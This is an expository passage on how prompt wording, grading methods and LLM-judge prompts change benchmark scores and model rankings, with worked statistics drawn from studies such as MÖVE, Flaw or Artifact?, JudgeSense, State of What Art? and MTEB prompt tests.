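MÖVE, a benchmark for the German public sector, offers a direct test of how much a fuller prompt changes a result. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, had 15 of their 39 models summarise 850 EU legal documents under three prompts. The generic prompt was a single line. The standard one, which MÖVE normally uses, gave the model the role of an adviser specialising in legal summaries and asked for a comprehensive overview. The specific one asked for four sections, modelled on the official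 summaries in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. (Their paper prints the generic prompt as an instruction to translate the text. This is probably a slip for "summarize", since scores under it were nearly as high as under the others.)

The overall score averages three measures. Two compare a summary's meaning with that of the official summary, and the third uses a language model to check the facts. The mean over the 15 models rose from 0.673 with the generic prompt to 0.681 with the standard one and 0.694 with the specific one. These gains are small next to the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. For the median model, the best and worst prompts were 0.034 apart, or 14% of that gap.

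Part of the gain may come from closer resemblance to the reference summaries rather than from better summaries, because the specific prompt described how the references were organised and two of the three measures reward resemblance to them. The 14% also depends on which models were tested. They ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters or more, and among models that perform similarly, the same prompt effect would be a much larger share of the gap.

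Rankings changed more than the scores suggest. Dalerci and colleagues compared them with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that looks at every pair of models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Fifteen models make 105 pairs. Between the generic and standard prompts, 16 pairs swapped places (tau = 0.695). Between the standard and specific prompts, 22 pairs did (tau = 0.581), and between the generic and specific prompts, 12 did (tau = 0.771). The generic and specific rankings were closer to each other than either was to the standard ranking, so adding detail did not move the models steadily towards some true order.

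Individual models moved by up to seven places. Most of the movement was in the middle of the table, where a change of 0.01 or 0.02 is enough to pass several others, while the top and bottom groups stayed separate. A ministry could use any of the three prompts to rule out the weakest models, but not to choose between the sixth and the ninth.

### Politeness, formatting and the pass mark

A request for a particular answer format adds a requirement to a prompt, but the word "please" does not. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton business school. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond under four prompts and asked each question 100 times per prompt. The baseline prompt included a request to give the answer in a fixed sentence. A second prompt left out that request, which made it closer to how people normally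 ask questions. The other two began with "Please answer" and "I order you to answer".

GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points between the polite and commanding versions on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These are the largest gaps in 198 comparisons, but chance alone would produce largest gaps of only about 20 points. Over the whole test, the effects nearly cancelled. GPT-4o's totals did not differ significantly between the two versions, and GPT-4o mini's did at only one of three pass marks.

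Those pass marks counted a question as passed if the model got it right in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, or in at least 51. Adding the differences that Meincke and colleagues report to their guessing rate of 25% gives these approximate pass rates:

| Model | Format request | All 100 right | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | No | 22% | 30% | 46% |
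| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 30% | 33% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 17% | 23% | 42% |

At the strictest threshold, dropping the format request lowered GPT-4o's score by about nine points and GPT-4o mini's by about 12. At the loosest threshold, neither model's score changed significantly. The casual prompt seems to have made the answers less consistent without increasing the number of questions the models usually got wrong. This may be because free-form answers vary more in wording from run to run. An evaluator who needs a dependable system would therefore see a difference between the two prompts that wouldn't show up in a majority vote.

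Meincke and colleagues also conclude that neither model did significantly better than guessing at the strictest pass mark. Their 25% baseline is the expected score for someone who guesses once per question and repeats that answer 100 times. Someone who guessed again each time would almost never pass a question, so the comparison makes the models look worse than they were.

### Questionnaires that rule out having no opinion

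A short question about politics leaves a model free to decline, but many researchers who measure political opinions remove that option. The Political Compass Test, a popular instrument, is an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

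Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to force a choice. When Röttger and colleagues removed the forcing from their own prompts, four of ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one only 76% of the time. Of 100 invalid answers they read, 95 stated that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore changes what the test measures, from mostly whether a model picks a side to which side it picks under pressure.

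They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No statement showed the reverse pattern, which suggests that the questionnaire format pushed these models towards agreeing. Small changes in wording also mattered. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a statement instead of asking for its "perspective" moved it further on the compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

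*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses forced choice because it is consistent and practical for large comparisons, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. The 2024 results partly support this, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten paraphrases. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also found that the settings for how a model picks tokens had little overall effect on the results. The general direction of a model's lean therefore seems fairly robust, although its exact position is not.

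Newer work varies the prompts and lets models answer freely. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) does this with questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion study. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* by turning real users' writing requests, spelling mistakes included, into 3,916 templates and combining them with 212 political issues. They tested eight models on 1,000 of the templates, naming the issues in neutral terms. On at least 70% of the issues, each model took one stance in at least half of its texts. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 issues, staying neutral on 69 and clearly leaning for or against on 111. These are real defaults, but up to half of a model's texts on an issue could still differ from its usual stance. Finding the defaults therefore took many prompts, since any single one could have missed them.

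### Do users write casually too?

An unrefined prompt resembles what people type, which is the best argument for using one in an evaluation. Few users specify a role, a reader and an output format, so a carefully written prompt tests the model under conditions most users never create. Choosing sensible defaults is also a useful skill, which a fully specified prompt doesn't test.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this view. Kim and colleagues compared 718 logged requests from developers to coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from two versions of SWE-bench. In 88% of the real requests, the developer described the problem and added little or nothing else. The same was true of only 7% of the benchmark descriptions. They then used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 381 benchmark tasks in the style of the real requests, keeping the code and the correct fix the same.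 All seven models they tested solved fewer of the rewritten tasks than of the originals, by 6.4 percentage points on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing two models that had been at most one point ahead of it. The test did not include the strongest coding models.

The same experiment also shows why a casual style isn't enough to make a prompt realistic. When Kim and colleagues changed only the style and kept all the information, no model's score changed significantly. For bug fixes, leaving out what the program should do lowered scores by 8.0 points on average, while leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug and the software versions made no measurable difference. A prompt typed in lower case without punctuation would therefore look realistic but score like the formal one if it still stated the desired behaviour, which most developers omit.

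Users sometimes write long prompts. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), the hand-written prompts of MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, average 92 tokens, while those in WildBench, which come from logged conversations, average 499. The opening queries in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), another benchmark of real conversations, average 366. *Search Arena* (2025) found that prompts in WildChat, a large public log of chatbot conversations, were on average about ten times as long as those in its own log of questions to chatbots with web search. A few long pasted documents can raise these averages, so the typical prompt may be much shorter. Still, a one-line prompt that suits a search question may be unlike most requests for help with a report.

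Even the logs are imperfect samples. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate WildChat, although it is probably the best public dataset of its kind. People also change their prompts when they dislike an answer. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) followed WildChat users who edited and re-ran requests for stories, and found that their behaviour differed greatly from standard story-writing benchmarks. Scoring one answer to one prompt therefore leaves out part of what these users do.

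The defence from realism therefore requires a prompt distribution: the set of prompts that people could reasonably use, with a weight for how likely each one is. If $w(p)$ is the share of users who write prompt $p$, the score that matters to users as a group is

$$\bar{S}(m) = \sum_p w(p)\, S(m,p)$$

Suppose half of all users type "Summarize this", 30% add a length, and 20% add a length and a reader. Model A scores 62, 80 and 85 on these three requests, and model B scores 68, 70 and 75. The weighted average is 72 for A and 70 for B, but an evaluator who tested only "Summarize this" would put B ahead by six points. Choosing a user's prompt at random would at least give each request a chance of being tested that matches how often people use it. An evaluator's own first attempt doesn't do that, because the evaluator has seen the test questions and usually knows what the grader will look for.

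## How the grading method magnifies or hides prompt effects

A prompt affects the form of an answer as well as its content. Some graders mark an answer correct only if it is in a specific form, so a prompt that changes the form can lower the score even when the answer is still correct.

### Three ways to mark the same answer

The original MMLU code compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

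Other programs let the model write a response, then search it for a phrase like "the answer is" followed by a letter, and compare that letter with the correct one. If they find no such phrase, they mark the answer wrong.

An LLM judge is a second language model that grades the tested model's answers. It receives the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, with an instruction to decide whether the two answers match. Judges can also grade without a correct answer, for example by rating a summary from 1 to 5 or choosing the better of two replies.

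Suppose an evaluator asks which planet orbits the Sun in the least time, with Venus as option A and Mercury as option B, and ends the prompt with "Name the planet and give your reason." The model writes "Mercury, because it is the closest planet to the Sun." That is correct, but only the judge accepts it (the probabilities are invented):

| Grader | What it finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | "Mercury" has a probability of 0.9 as the next token, "A" 0.004 and "B" 0.003, so the answer counts as A | Wrong |
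| Pattern | No letter after "the answer is" | Wrong |
| LLM judge | "Mercury" matches the correct answer, "B. Mercury" | Right |

If the prompt had ended with "Answer:", as the MMLU template does, the model would probably have continued with "B", and a grader comparing letters would have marked it correct. An evaluator who compared letters under both prompts would record a prompt effect, even though the model knew the answer both times.

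Comparing only the probabilities of the answer letters can also hide a prompt effect. In an example from Hugging Face, the model gets the point because the right letter is more probable than the other three, even though the most probable next token is the word "Zygote" and the model would not have written that letter.

In chat models, the most probable letter and the written answer often differ. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gave four small open models the MMLU questions and asked for a single letter. Gemma-7B's most probable letter disagreed with its written answer 56.8% of the time, largely because it tended to start by repeating "Answer:". It scored 30.2% when graded by letter probabilities and 50.8% when graded by its written answers. Mistral-7B, which usually started with a letter, scored 53.2% and 53.6%. Its lead over Gemma was therefore 23 points when graded by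 letter probabilities, but less than three when graded by written answers.

*My Answer is C* (2024) likewise found that letter probabilities misrepresent what chat models write, and warns against using them, especially on sensitive topics. A model may decline to answer such a question in writing, but one letter will always be the most probable and be counted as its answer.

### One model, three MMLU scores

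In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that its top model, LLaMA-65B, had a much lower MMLU score there than in the paper that introduced it. To find out why, Hugging Face tested eight models with three programs: the original MMLU code, HELM, and the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the Harness. The Harness score was about 15 percentage points lower than the other two, a gap Hugging Face reported as 30% because it is about 30% of the lower score.

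All three programs put five worked examples before each question, and their prompts were nearly the same. HELM added the label "Question:". The Harness added "Question:" and "Choices:" and left out the line that names the subject. The grading differed more. The original code compared the four letters, and HELM had the model write an answer and required the right letter. The Harness compared the probabilities of the complete options, letter and text together. If an option $a$ consists of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, its log probability is

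$$\log P(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so longer options tend to get lower totals. An option of ten tokens that average -0.5 totals -5, and one of five tokens that average -0.8 totals -4. The shorter option scores higher, even though its tokens are less probable on average. Dividing each total by the number of tokens would reverse the result, and the evaluator must decide whether to do so.

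Falcon-40B ranked first with the Harness, at 52.7%, but third with the other two programs. The strongest models lost points under the Harness and some of the weakest gained (GPT-NeoX-20B rose from about 26% to 33%), so the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 38 points to 19. The Harness and HELM rankings still had a rank correlation of 0.90, even though different models came first.

Hugging Face changed the prompt and the grader together, so its comparison can't fully separate their effects. The grader is the more likely cause of the score differences, because judging complete options by their probability is a different task from picking a letter. Changing a couple of labels in the prompt should matter little after five worked examples. Volunteers later rewrote the Harness's MMLU test to match the original. In May 2024, Mai and Liang released every prompt and raw answer along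 with their MMLU scores.

### Does prompt sensitivity disappear with a better grader?

The research that established prompt sensitivity often graded answers by letter probabilities or rigid pattern matching, so some of that sensitivity might come from the grading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of it does. They tested seven models: small open ones from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, plus GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each model on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark, which they paraphrased with help from GPT-4o.

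The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, the answer format they request and their option labels. Eight use letters as labels and four use numbers. Hua and colleagues first graded the models by a conventional method, which for the three multiple-choice benchmarks meant comparing the probabilities of the options. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, given the correct answer.

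The clearest case is Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When graded by option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When graded by the judge, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Guessing would score 25%, so the lowest score understates a model that gets 90% of these questions right in writing. The numbered templates may have caused the low scores. If all four had scored 25% and the eight lettered ones 90%, the standard deviation would be 0.31, close to the actual 0.28.

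The paper also states that Gemma-2's accuracy varied by 0.17 under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. If the highest and lowest of 12 scores are $R$ apart, those two alone contribute at least $R^2/2$ to the sum of squared distances from the average. The standard deviation $s$ therefore satisfies

$$s^2 \ge \frac{R^2}{2 \times 12}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R \le s\sqrt{24}$$

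With the value of 0.0046 from the paper's table, the range is at most 0.023. The authors probably meant 0.017.

For rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation. With $K$ models and $d_k$ as the number of places that model $k$ moves between two templates, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

They averaged this over all pairs of templates. OpenbookQA has elementary science questions, NarrativeQA has questions about novels and film scripts, MATH has competition problems, and SimpleQA has short factual questions.

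| Benchmark | Conventional grader | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | none available | – | 0.81 |

(For NarrativeQA, the text of the paper gives 0.40 where its table has 0.59.)

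On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the first two columns can be compared fairly because they cover the same four open models. If two templates rank four models the same way except for one swapped pair of neighbours, their correlation is 0.8, so an average of 0.92 on ARC-Challenge means that well over half of the template pairs put the models in exactly the same order. The average of 0.50 on GPQA-Diamond is lower than one such swap would give. The figure for all seven models is much higher, at 0.90, probably because the commercial models were far enough ahead of the open ones that the two groups rarely mixed. On a hard test with similar models, a better grader helped a lot, but the ranking still depended on the template.

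It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to the judge. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues switched from probabilities to written answers when they replaced a fixed rule with a judge. Applying a decent matching pattern to the written answers might have produced much of the same improvement. Their results on MATH support this, since the conventional grader there already reads written answers and recognises equivalent expressions, and it was as stable as the judge. The conventional grader for NarrativeQA was less stable. It counts shared words, so it gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference is "50 years".

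The improvement also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023, whose standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02 when the judge graded its answers. Some of the alarming early findings about prompt sensitivity may therefore have been partly due to the grading method.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark answers by hand. For each benchmark, the students saw 50 questions with one model's answers under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But on the other 27%, the model answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA-Diamond, where the model was Gemma-2, only 52% of the questions had the same result under every template.

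This is a strict test, since one odd answer in 12 is enough to make a question count as unstable. The paper also reports Fleiss' kappa, which takes into account how many of the 12 answers differ. It is 1 if the templates always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. For marks of right and wrong, kappa can be converted into the prompt's share of the variance, the measure that Brittlebench uses:

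$$\text{prompt share} = \frac{11}{12}\,(1-\kappa)$$

On GPQA-Diamond, kappa was 0.67, so the prompt accounted for about 30% of the variance. On the other five benchmarks, its share was between 19% and 25%. Brittlebench attributed about half of the variance to the prompt for most open models, using rougher edits and an automatic grader. The prompt effect was therefore clearly smaller with clean rewording and human grading, but not negligible. The estimates for the six benchmarks are rough because they come from one model and 50 questions per benchmark.

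Gemma-2's average on GPQA-Diamond barely changed between templates when the judge graded the answers, so the changes on individual questions must have largely cancelled out. Results from a single template are therefore a poor guide to which questions the model will get right, which matters when checking where a new version of a model has improved.

### Why Brittlebench found larger effects

Hua and colleagues conclude in *Flaw or Artifact?* that modern models are more robust to prompt templates than people thought, while Romanou and colleagues conclude from Brittlebench that even frontier models are fragile. But Brittlebench edits the question and keeps the requested answer format fixed, whereas *Flaw or Artifact?* keeps the question and varies the text around it, including the format, without adding typos or padding.

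The studies largely agree on clean paraphrases, where their tests are most similar. In Brittlebench, paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and the larger losses came mostly from word-level edits and padding.

The padded scores that fell below chance probably include grading errors of the kind Hua and colleagues describe. Brittlebench tells models to put their choice inside an answer tag, and its grader ignores everything outside the tag. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. If the answers the grader did read were at least as accurate as guesses, it must have missed roughly half of the answers or more.

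Typos are harder to explain this way. They lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points, and missing small words lowered it by 4.6, even though the model kept to the answer format well enough that padding lowered its score by at most 1.9. Most of the extra errors were therefore probably wrong answers rather than formatting failures. Wang and colleagues tested the grader's role more directly by measuring how much answers varied under typos. They used entropy, which is 0 if the answer never changes. For Gemma-7B, entropy was 0.60 when they took the answer from letter probabilities and 0.40 when they took it from the written text, so reading the text removed a third of the inconsistency. For Mistral-7B, it made almost no difference.

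The 12 multiple-choice templates also leave out any request to reason step by step, though such a request can raise some models' scores a lot. The results of Hua and colleagues are therefore good evidence that a tidy default prompt and a tidy paraphrase of it will usually give similar averages if the grader reads the answers correctly, but they don't cover prompts that contain mistakes or ask the model to work through the question differently.

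### A judge has a prompt of its own

An LLM judge can remove one prompt effect but introduce another, because the judge also needs a prompt. Hua and colleagues checked their judge by replacing it with GPT-4o mini on ARC-Challenge. The two judges gave almost the same results except for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores had a standard deviation across templates of 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o mini judged them. Most of Gemini's apparent prompt sensitivity was therefore due to the judge. The check changed the judge model but not the wording of its prompt.

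Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested the wording with 25 judges and 880 items that people had already labelled. One judge prompt asks whether a statement is "factually correct", for example, and its paraphrase asks whether the statement is "accurate". A judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated each prompt unchanged. They took the agreement between two wordings and subtracted the judge's agreement with itself:

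$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on a repeat}$$

When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries, it gave the same rating 99.8% of the time on a repeat and 79.2% of the time after rewording, a loss of about 21 points. These are the average losses:

| Task | Possible verdicts | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
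| Accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two replies | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Coherence did worst mainly because a five-point scale offers more ways to disagree. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. After allowing for the similarity of judges from the same company, they could not establish that the loss for replies and passages was above two points, their threshold for practical importance. Judges that often contradict themselves look better on this measure than they should, because they have less agreement to lose.

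These judges had no correct answer to consult, while the judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* did. Deciding whether "Mercury" matches "B. Mercury" requires little interpretation, and on multiple-choice questions that judge agreed almost perfectly with the students. JudgeSense therefore doesn't undermine those results, but it limits how far they extend to summaries, essays and conversations, which have no answer key.

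Smaller studies differ on how much the wording of a judge prompt matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times under each of two equivalent judge prompts. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in five of the 20 combinations of model and question. Some of those changes may be noise, because the pairs were deliberately close in quality and, in the main experiment, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority even when the prompt stayed the same.

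*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports more stability. A Qwen3.5 judge decided whether a model had agreed with a view, disagreed or stayed neutral, and it repeated 275 of 299 verdicts (92%) after its prompt was changed. That judge agreed with other judge models 77% to 90% of the time, so the choice of judge mattered more than the wording. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a new prompt changed about 30% of summary ratings by one point, but the ratings agreed with human ones about as well as before.

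A shift like that does little harm to a comparison if it affects all models equally. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried 100 judge prompts with GPT-4o mini on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow open-ended instructions. Some prompts raised or lowered the scores of all four tested models together. But the ranking of the models, which were similar in ability, still changed under 36% of the prompts.

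## Where the default prompt falls among equivalent prompts

Most published scores come from a single default prompt. How misleading such a score is depends on where it falls among the scores that equivalent prompts would produce. If default scores usually fell near the middle, they would be decent estimates of the average, however widely the other scores varied.

Divergence measures how far the default is from that average, in standard deviations. Let $p_0$ be the default prompt, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of a model's scores over equivalent prompts. Then

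$$D = \frac{S(m,p_0)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose five equivalent prompts give a model scores of 62, 66, 68, 70 and 74. The mean is 68. The squared distances from the mean are 36, 4, 0, 4 and 36, which average 16, so the standard deviation is 4. A default that scores 74 has a divergence of (74 - 68)/4 = 1.5, and a default that scores 62 has a divergence of -1.5.

A large divergence can still be a small error, because divergence is measured in standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 0.4 points instead of 4, a divergence of 1.5 would be 0.6 points, which hardly anyone would care about. Some divergence is also normal. If scores follow a bell curve, a prompt picked at random scores more than one standard deviation from the mean about a third of the time.

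### Hundreds of paraphrases of one instruction

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), the founding study on this question, introduced the divergence measure. It tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million test instances in total. Ten tasks came from LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter. The rest came from BIG-bench Hard and BIG-bench Lite, both subsets of a large, varied benchmark.

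Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write about 5,000 new instructions for LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard using three methods: rewording the original, describing the task and then writing instructions from that description, and following a similar process in three steps. A team member read all of them and rejected 10% for LMENTRY and 16% for BIG-bench Hard. The team reports that this left about 240 paraphrases per LMENTRY task and 175 per BIG-bench Hard task, but their totals of valid paraphrases work out to about 219 and 147 per task.

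They published the divergence of 16 open models on the ten LMENTRY tasks. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Tasks above +1 | Tasks below -1 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 7 | 0 | -0.62 | 2.43 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4 | 0 | -0.52 | 2.53 |
| Falcon-7B | 4 | 0 | -0.86 | 2.40 |
| MPT-7B | 1 | 3 | -2.08 | 1.30 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0 | 1 | -3.77 | 0.79 |
| T0pp | 0 | 0 | -0.71 | 0.46 |

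With the original instructions, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its own average on seven of the ten tasks, so anyone who used them would have overestimated it. T0pp's scores with the original instructions were close to its average throughout. On one task, the same instructions put Falcon-7B 2.40 standard deviations above its average and Flan-T5-XXL 3.77 below its own.

The divergence was above +1 in 32 of the 160 combinations of model and task and below -1 in nine, so the default was more than one deviation away in 26% of cases. That is less than the one in three expected for a single random prompt, but more than the 8% or so expected for the average of three. The second comparison is the right one if Mizrahi and colleagues averaged the results over the three original instructions for each task, as LMENTRY does.

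They also ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models, from davinci to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The original instructions scored above the estimated average in 72.5% of cases, and added 21 points on average for davinci, the oldest of the four.

Very small edits could greatly lower one model's score and greatly raise another's. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction asking for a word without a given letter lowered Flan-T5-large's score from 54% to 12% and raised the bigger Flan-T5-XL's from 19% to 81%. Across all template pairs that differed only in this word, the average change was -28 points for Flan-T5-large and +46 for Flan-T5-XL. The scores are consistent with a test of only 26 items, presumably one for each letter of the alphabet, so each item is worth almost four points. A test that small gives imprecise scores, but that can't explain Flan-T5-XL's 62-point gain.

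### Kendall's W

Edits like this one change the order of the models. To measure how well all the templates for a task agreed on the order, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's $W$. With $T$ templates and $K$ models, let $R_k$ be the sum of model $k$'s ranks over all the templates, and let $\bar{R}$ be the average of these sums. Then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_k (R_k - \bar{R})^2}{T^2(K^3-K)}$$

If every template gives the same order of models, the rank sums are as far apart as possible and $W$ is 1. If the orders are unrelated, every model has about the same rank sum and $W$ is close to 0.

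Suppose three templates rank models A, B and C. The first gives the order ABC, the second ACB and the third BAC. The rank sums are 4 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C, with an average of 6. The squared distances from the average add up to 8, so $W = 12 \times 8 / (9 \times 24) = 0.44$.

Across the 39 tasks, $W$ ranged from 0.271, for writing a word without a given letter, to 0.913, for a logic task in BIG-bench Lite. All ten LMENTRY tasks were at or below 0.54, while the BIG-bench Hard tasks were between 0.63 and 0.87. With this many templates, $W$ is nearly the same as the average Spearman correlation between two templates, so the LMENTRY values are similar to the correlations Hua and colleagues found with conventional graders, which were lower than those they found with a language model judge.

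Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of 25 tasks had at least one pair of templates with a negative rank correlation. This is weaker evidence than $W$ because 200 templates make almost 20,000 pairs, and at least one of them is likely to have a very low correlation.

These results are probably a poor guide to the size of the effect today. The open models had at most 15 billion parameters, and all 20 models are now several years old. Mizrahi and colleagues chose the ten LMENTRY tasks with the lowest scores, expecting these to show differences between models. On the BIG-bench tasks, they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference string exactly. They describe this rule as somewhat strict, and strict grading can magnify prompt effects.

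### Embedding models, which write no answers

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines use these models to find passages that match a query. Many recent embedding models also take a short instruction along with the text. One common explanation for prompt effects is that a grader misread the model's answer, but this can't apply to embedding models because they don't write answers.

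MTEB, the usual benchmark for embedding models, uses one instruction per task, which comes from either the benchmark or the model's developer. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) compared these defaults with 38 to 45 alternatives per task. Three language models wrote the alternatives, which averaged about eight words. The study tested six embedding models on 11 tasks covering search, classification, clustering and judging how similar two texts are.

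Some defaults overstated a model and others understated it. The three models in the BGE family use the same default for every task, an instruction to represent the sentence for searching relevant passages. These are the scores of bge-base, on a scale where higher is better:

| Task | Default | Best prompt | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touché (finding arguments) | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.035 |
| FEVER (finding evidence for claims) | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.500 |
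| STS14 (similarity of texts) | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.597 |
| STS22 (similarity of news articles) | 0.466 | 0.678 | 0.466 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.417 | 0.518 | 0.417 |

An instruction about search understandably works well for search and badly for sentiment. But it was also the best prompt on STS14 and the worst on STS22, which is harder to explain because both tasks involve judging how similar two texts are. Nobody could have predicted the direction of the error from the type of task alone.

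Most of the six models had reported scores above the median score across their prompts. On STS14 and STS15, the default was the best prompt for all six, which would be very unlikely if each default were drawn at random from the same pool of prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this can happen without intent to cheat, if developers report the prompt that worked best during development.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then simulated how prompt selection affects the ranking. In a mild scenario, one model gets its best prompt on every task and the other five keep their defaults. This moved bge-large from fifth place to third, ahead of multilingual-e5-large. But when they repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the tasks and prompts, bge-large's average rank only improved from 4.1 to 3.9, and multilingual-e5-large stayed ahead with 3.1. The two smaller BGE models gained about one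 place each. The top two models did not gain, because they already led with their defaults.

In the adversarial scenario, one model gets its best prompt and all the others get their worst. Any of the six models could then rank first, including bge-small, which was last with the default prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present this as an upper bound, since developers who submit to MTEB can set prompts only for their own models. Only someone who controls every prompt could produce such a ranking, such as a company comparing its own model with its rivals' models.

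The six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, so larger embedding models may behave differently.

### Why defaults often score above average

A model may do better with a default prompt because its training data included that wording or something close to it. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) compared instructions from the tested models' training data with new ones that 36 graduate students in language processing wrote for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench Lite. For the five models in the main comparison, overall accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the new instructions.

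In a follow-up test, Flan-T5-XXL did better with an instruction from its training that described the wrong task than with a correct instruction it hadn't seen. MMLU scores changed much less than BIG-bench scores, probably because the students' instructions for multiple-choice questions resembled those seen in training. A popular default can therefore have an advantage unrelated to its clarity. To avoid this problem, Mizrahi and colleagues used the students' instructions for the BIG-bench Lite tasks, since the students wrote them after the models were trained. The rankings still varied between instructions.

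The original wording of benchmark questions may give a similar advantage. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. They built 1,000 versions of each test by randomly choosing the original or one of the paraphrases for each question. On MMLU, 28 of 34 models scored higher with the original wording than with these mixed versions, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Six of the 34 models had nearly identical scores close to chance, as if they always picked the same option, so rewording could hardly have lowered their scores.

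This result is better evidence of the error's direction than of its size. Each mixed test combines thousands of wording choices, so most of the variation averages out. If rewording made a model equally likely to be right or wrong on a fifth of about 15,000 questions and didn't affect the rest, the standard deviation between mixed tests would be only about 0.2 points. An original score one point above the mean would then have a divergence of 5. Lunardi and colleagues also found that the rankings barely changed, with Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark. They suggest that models may have memorised older benchmarks, but the link with a benchmark's age was weak and not statistically significant.

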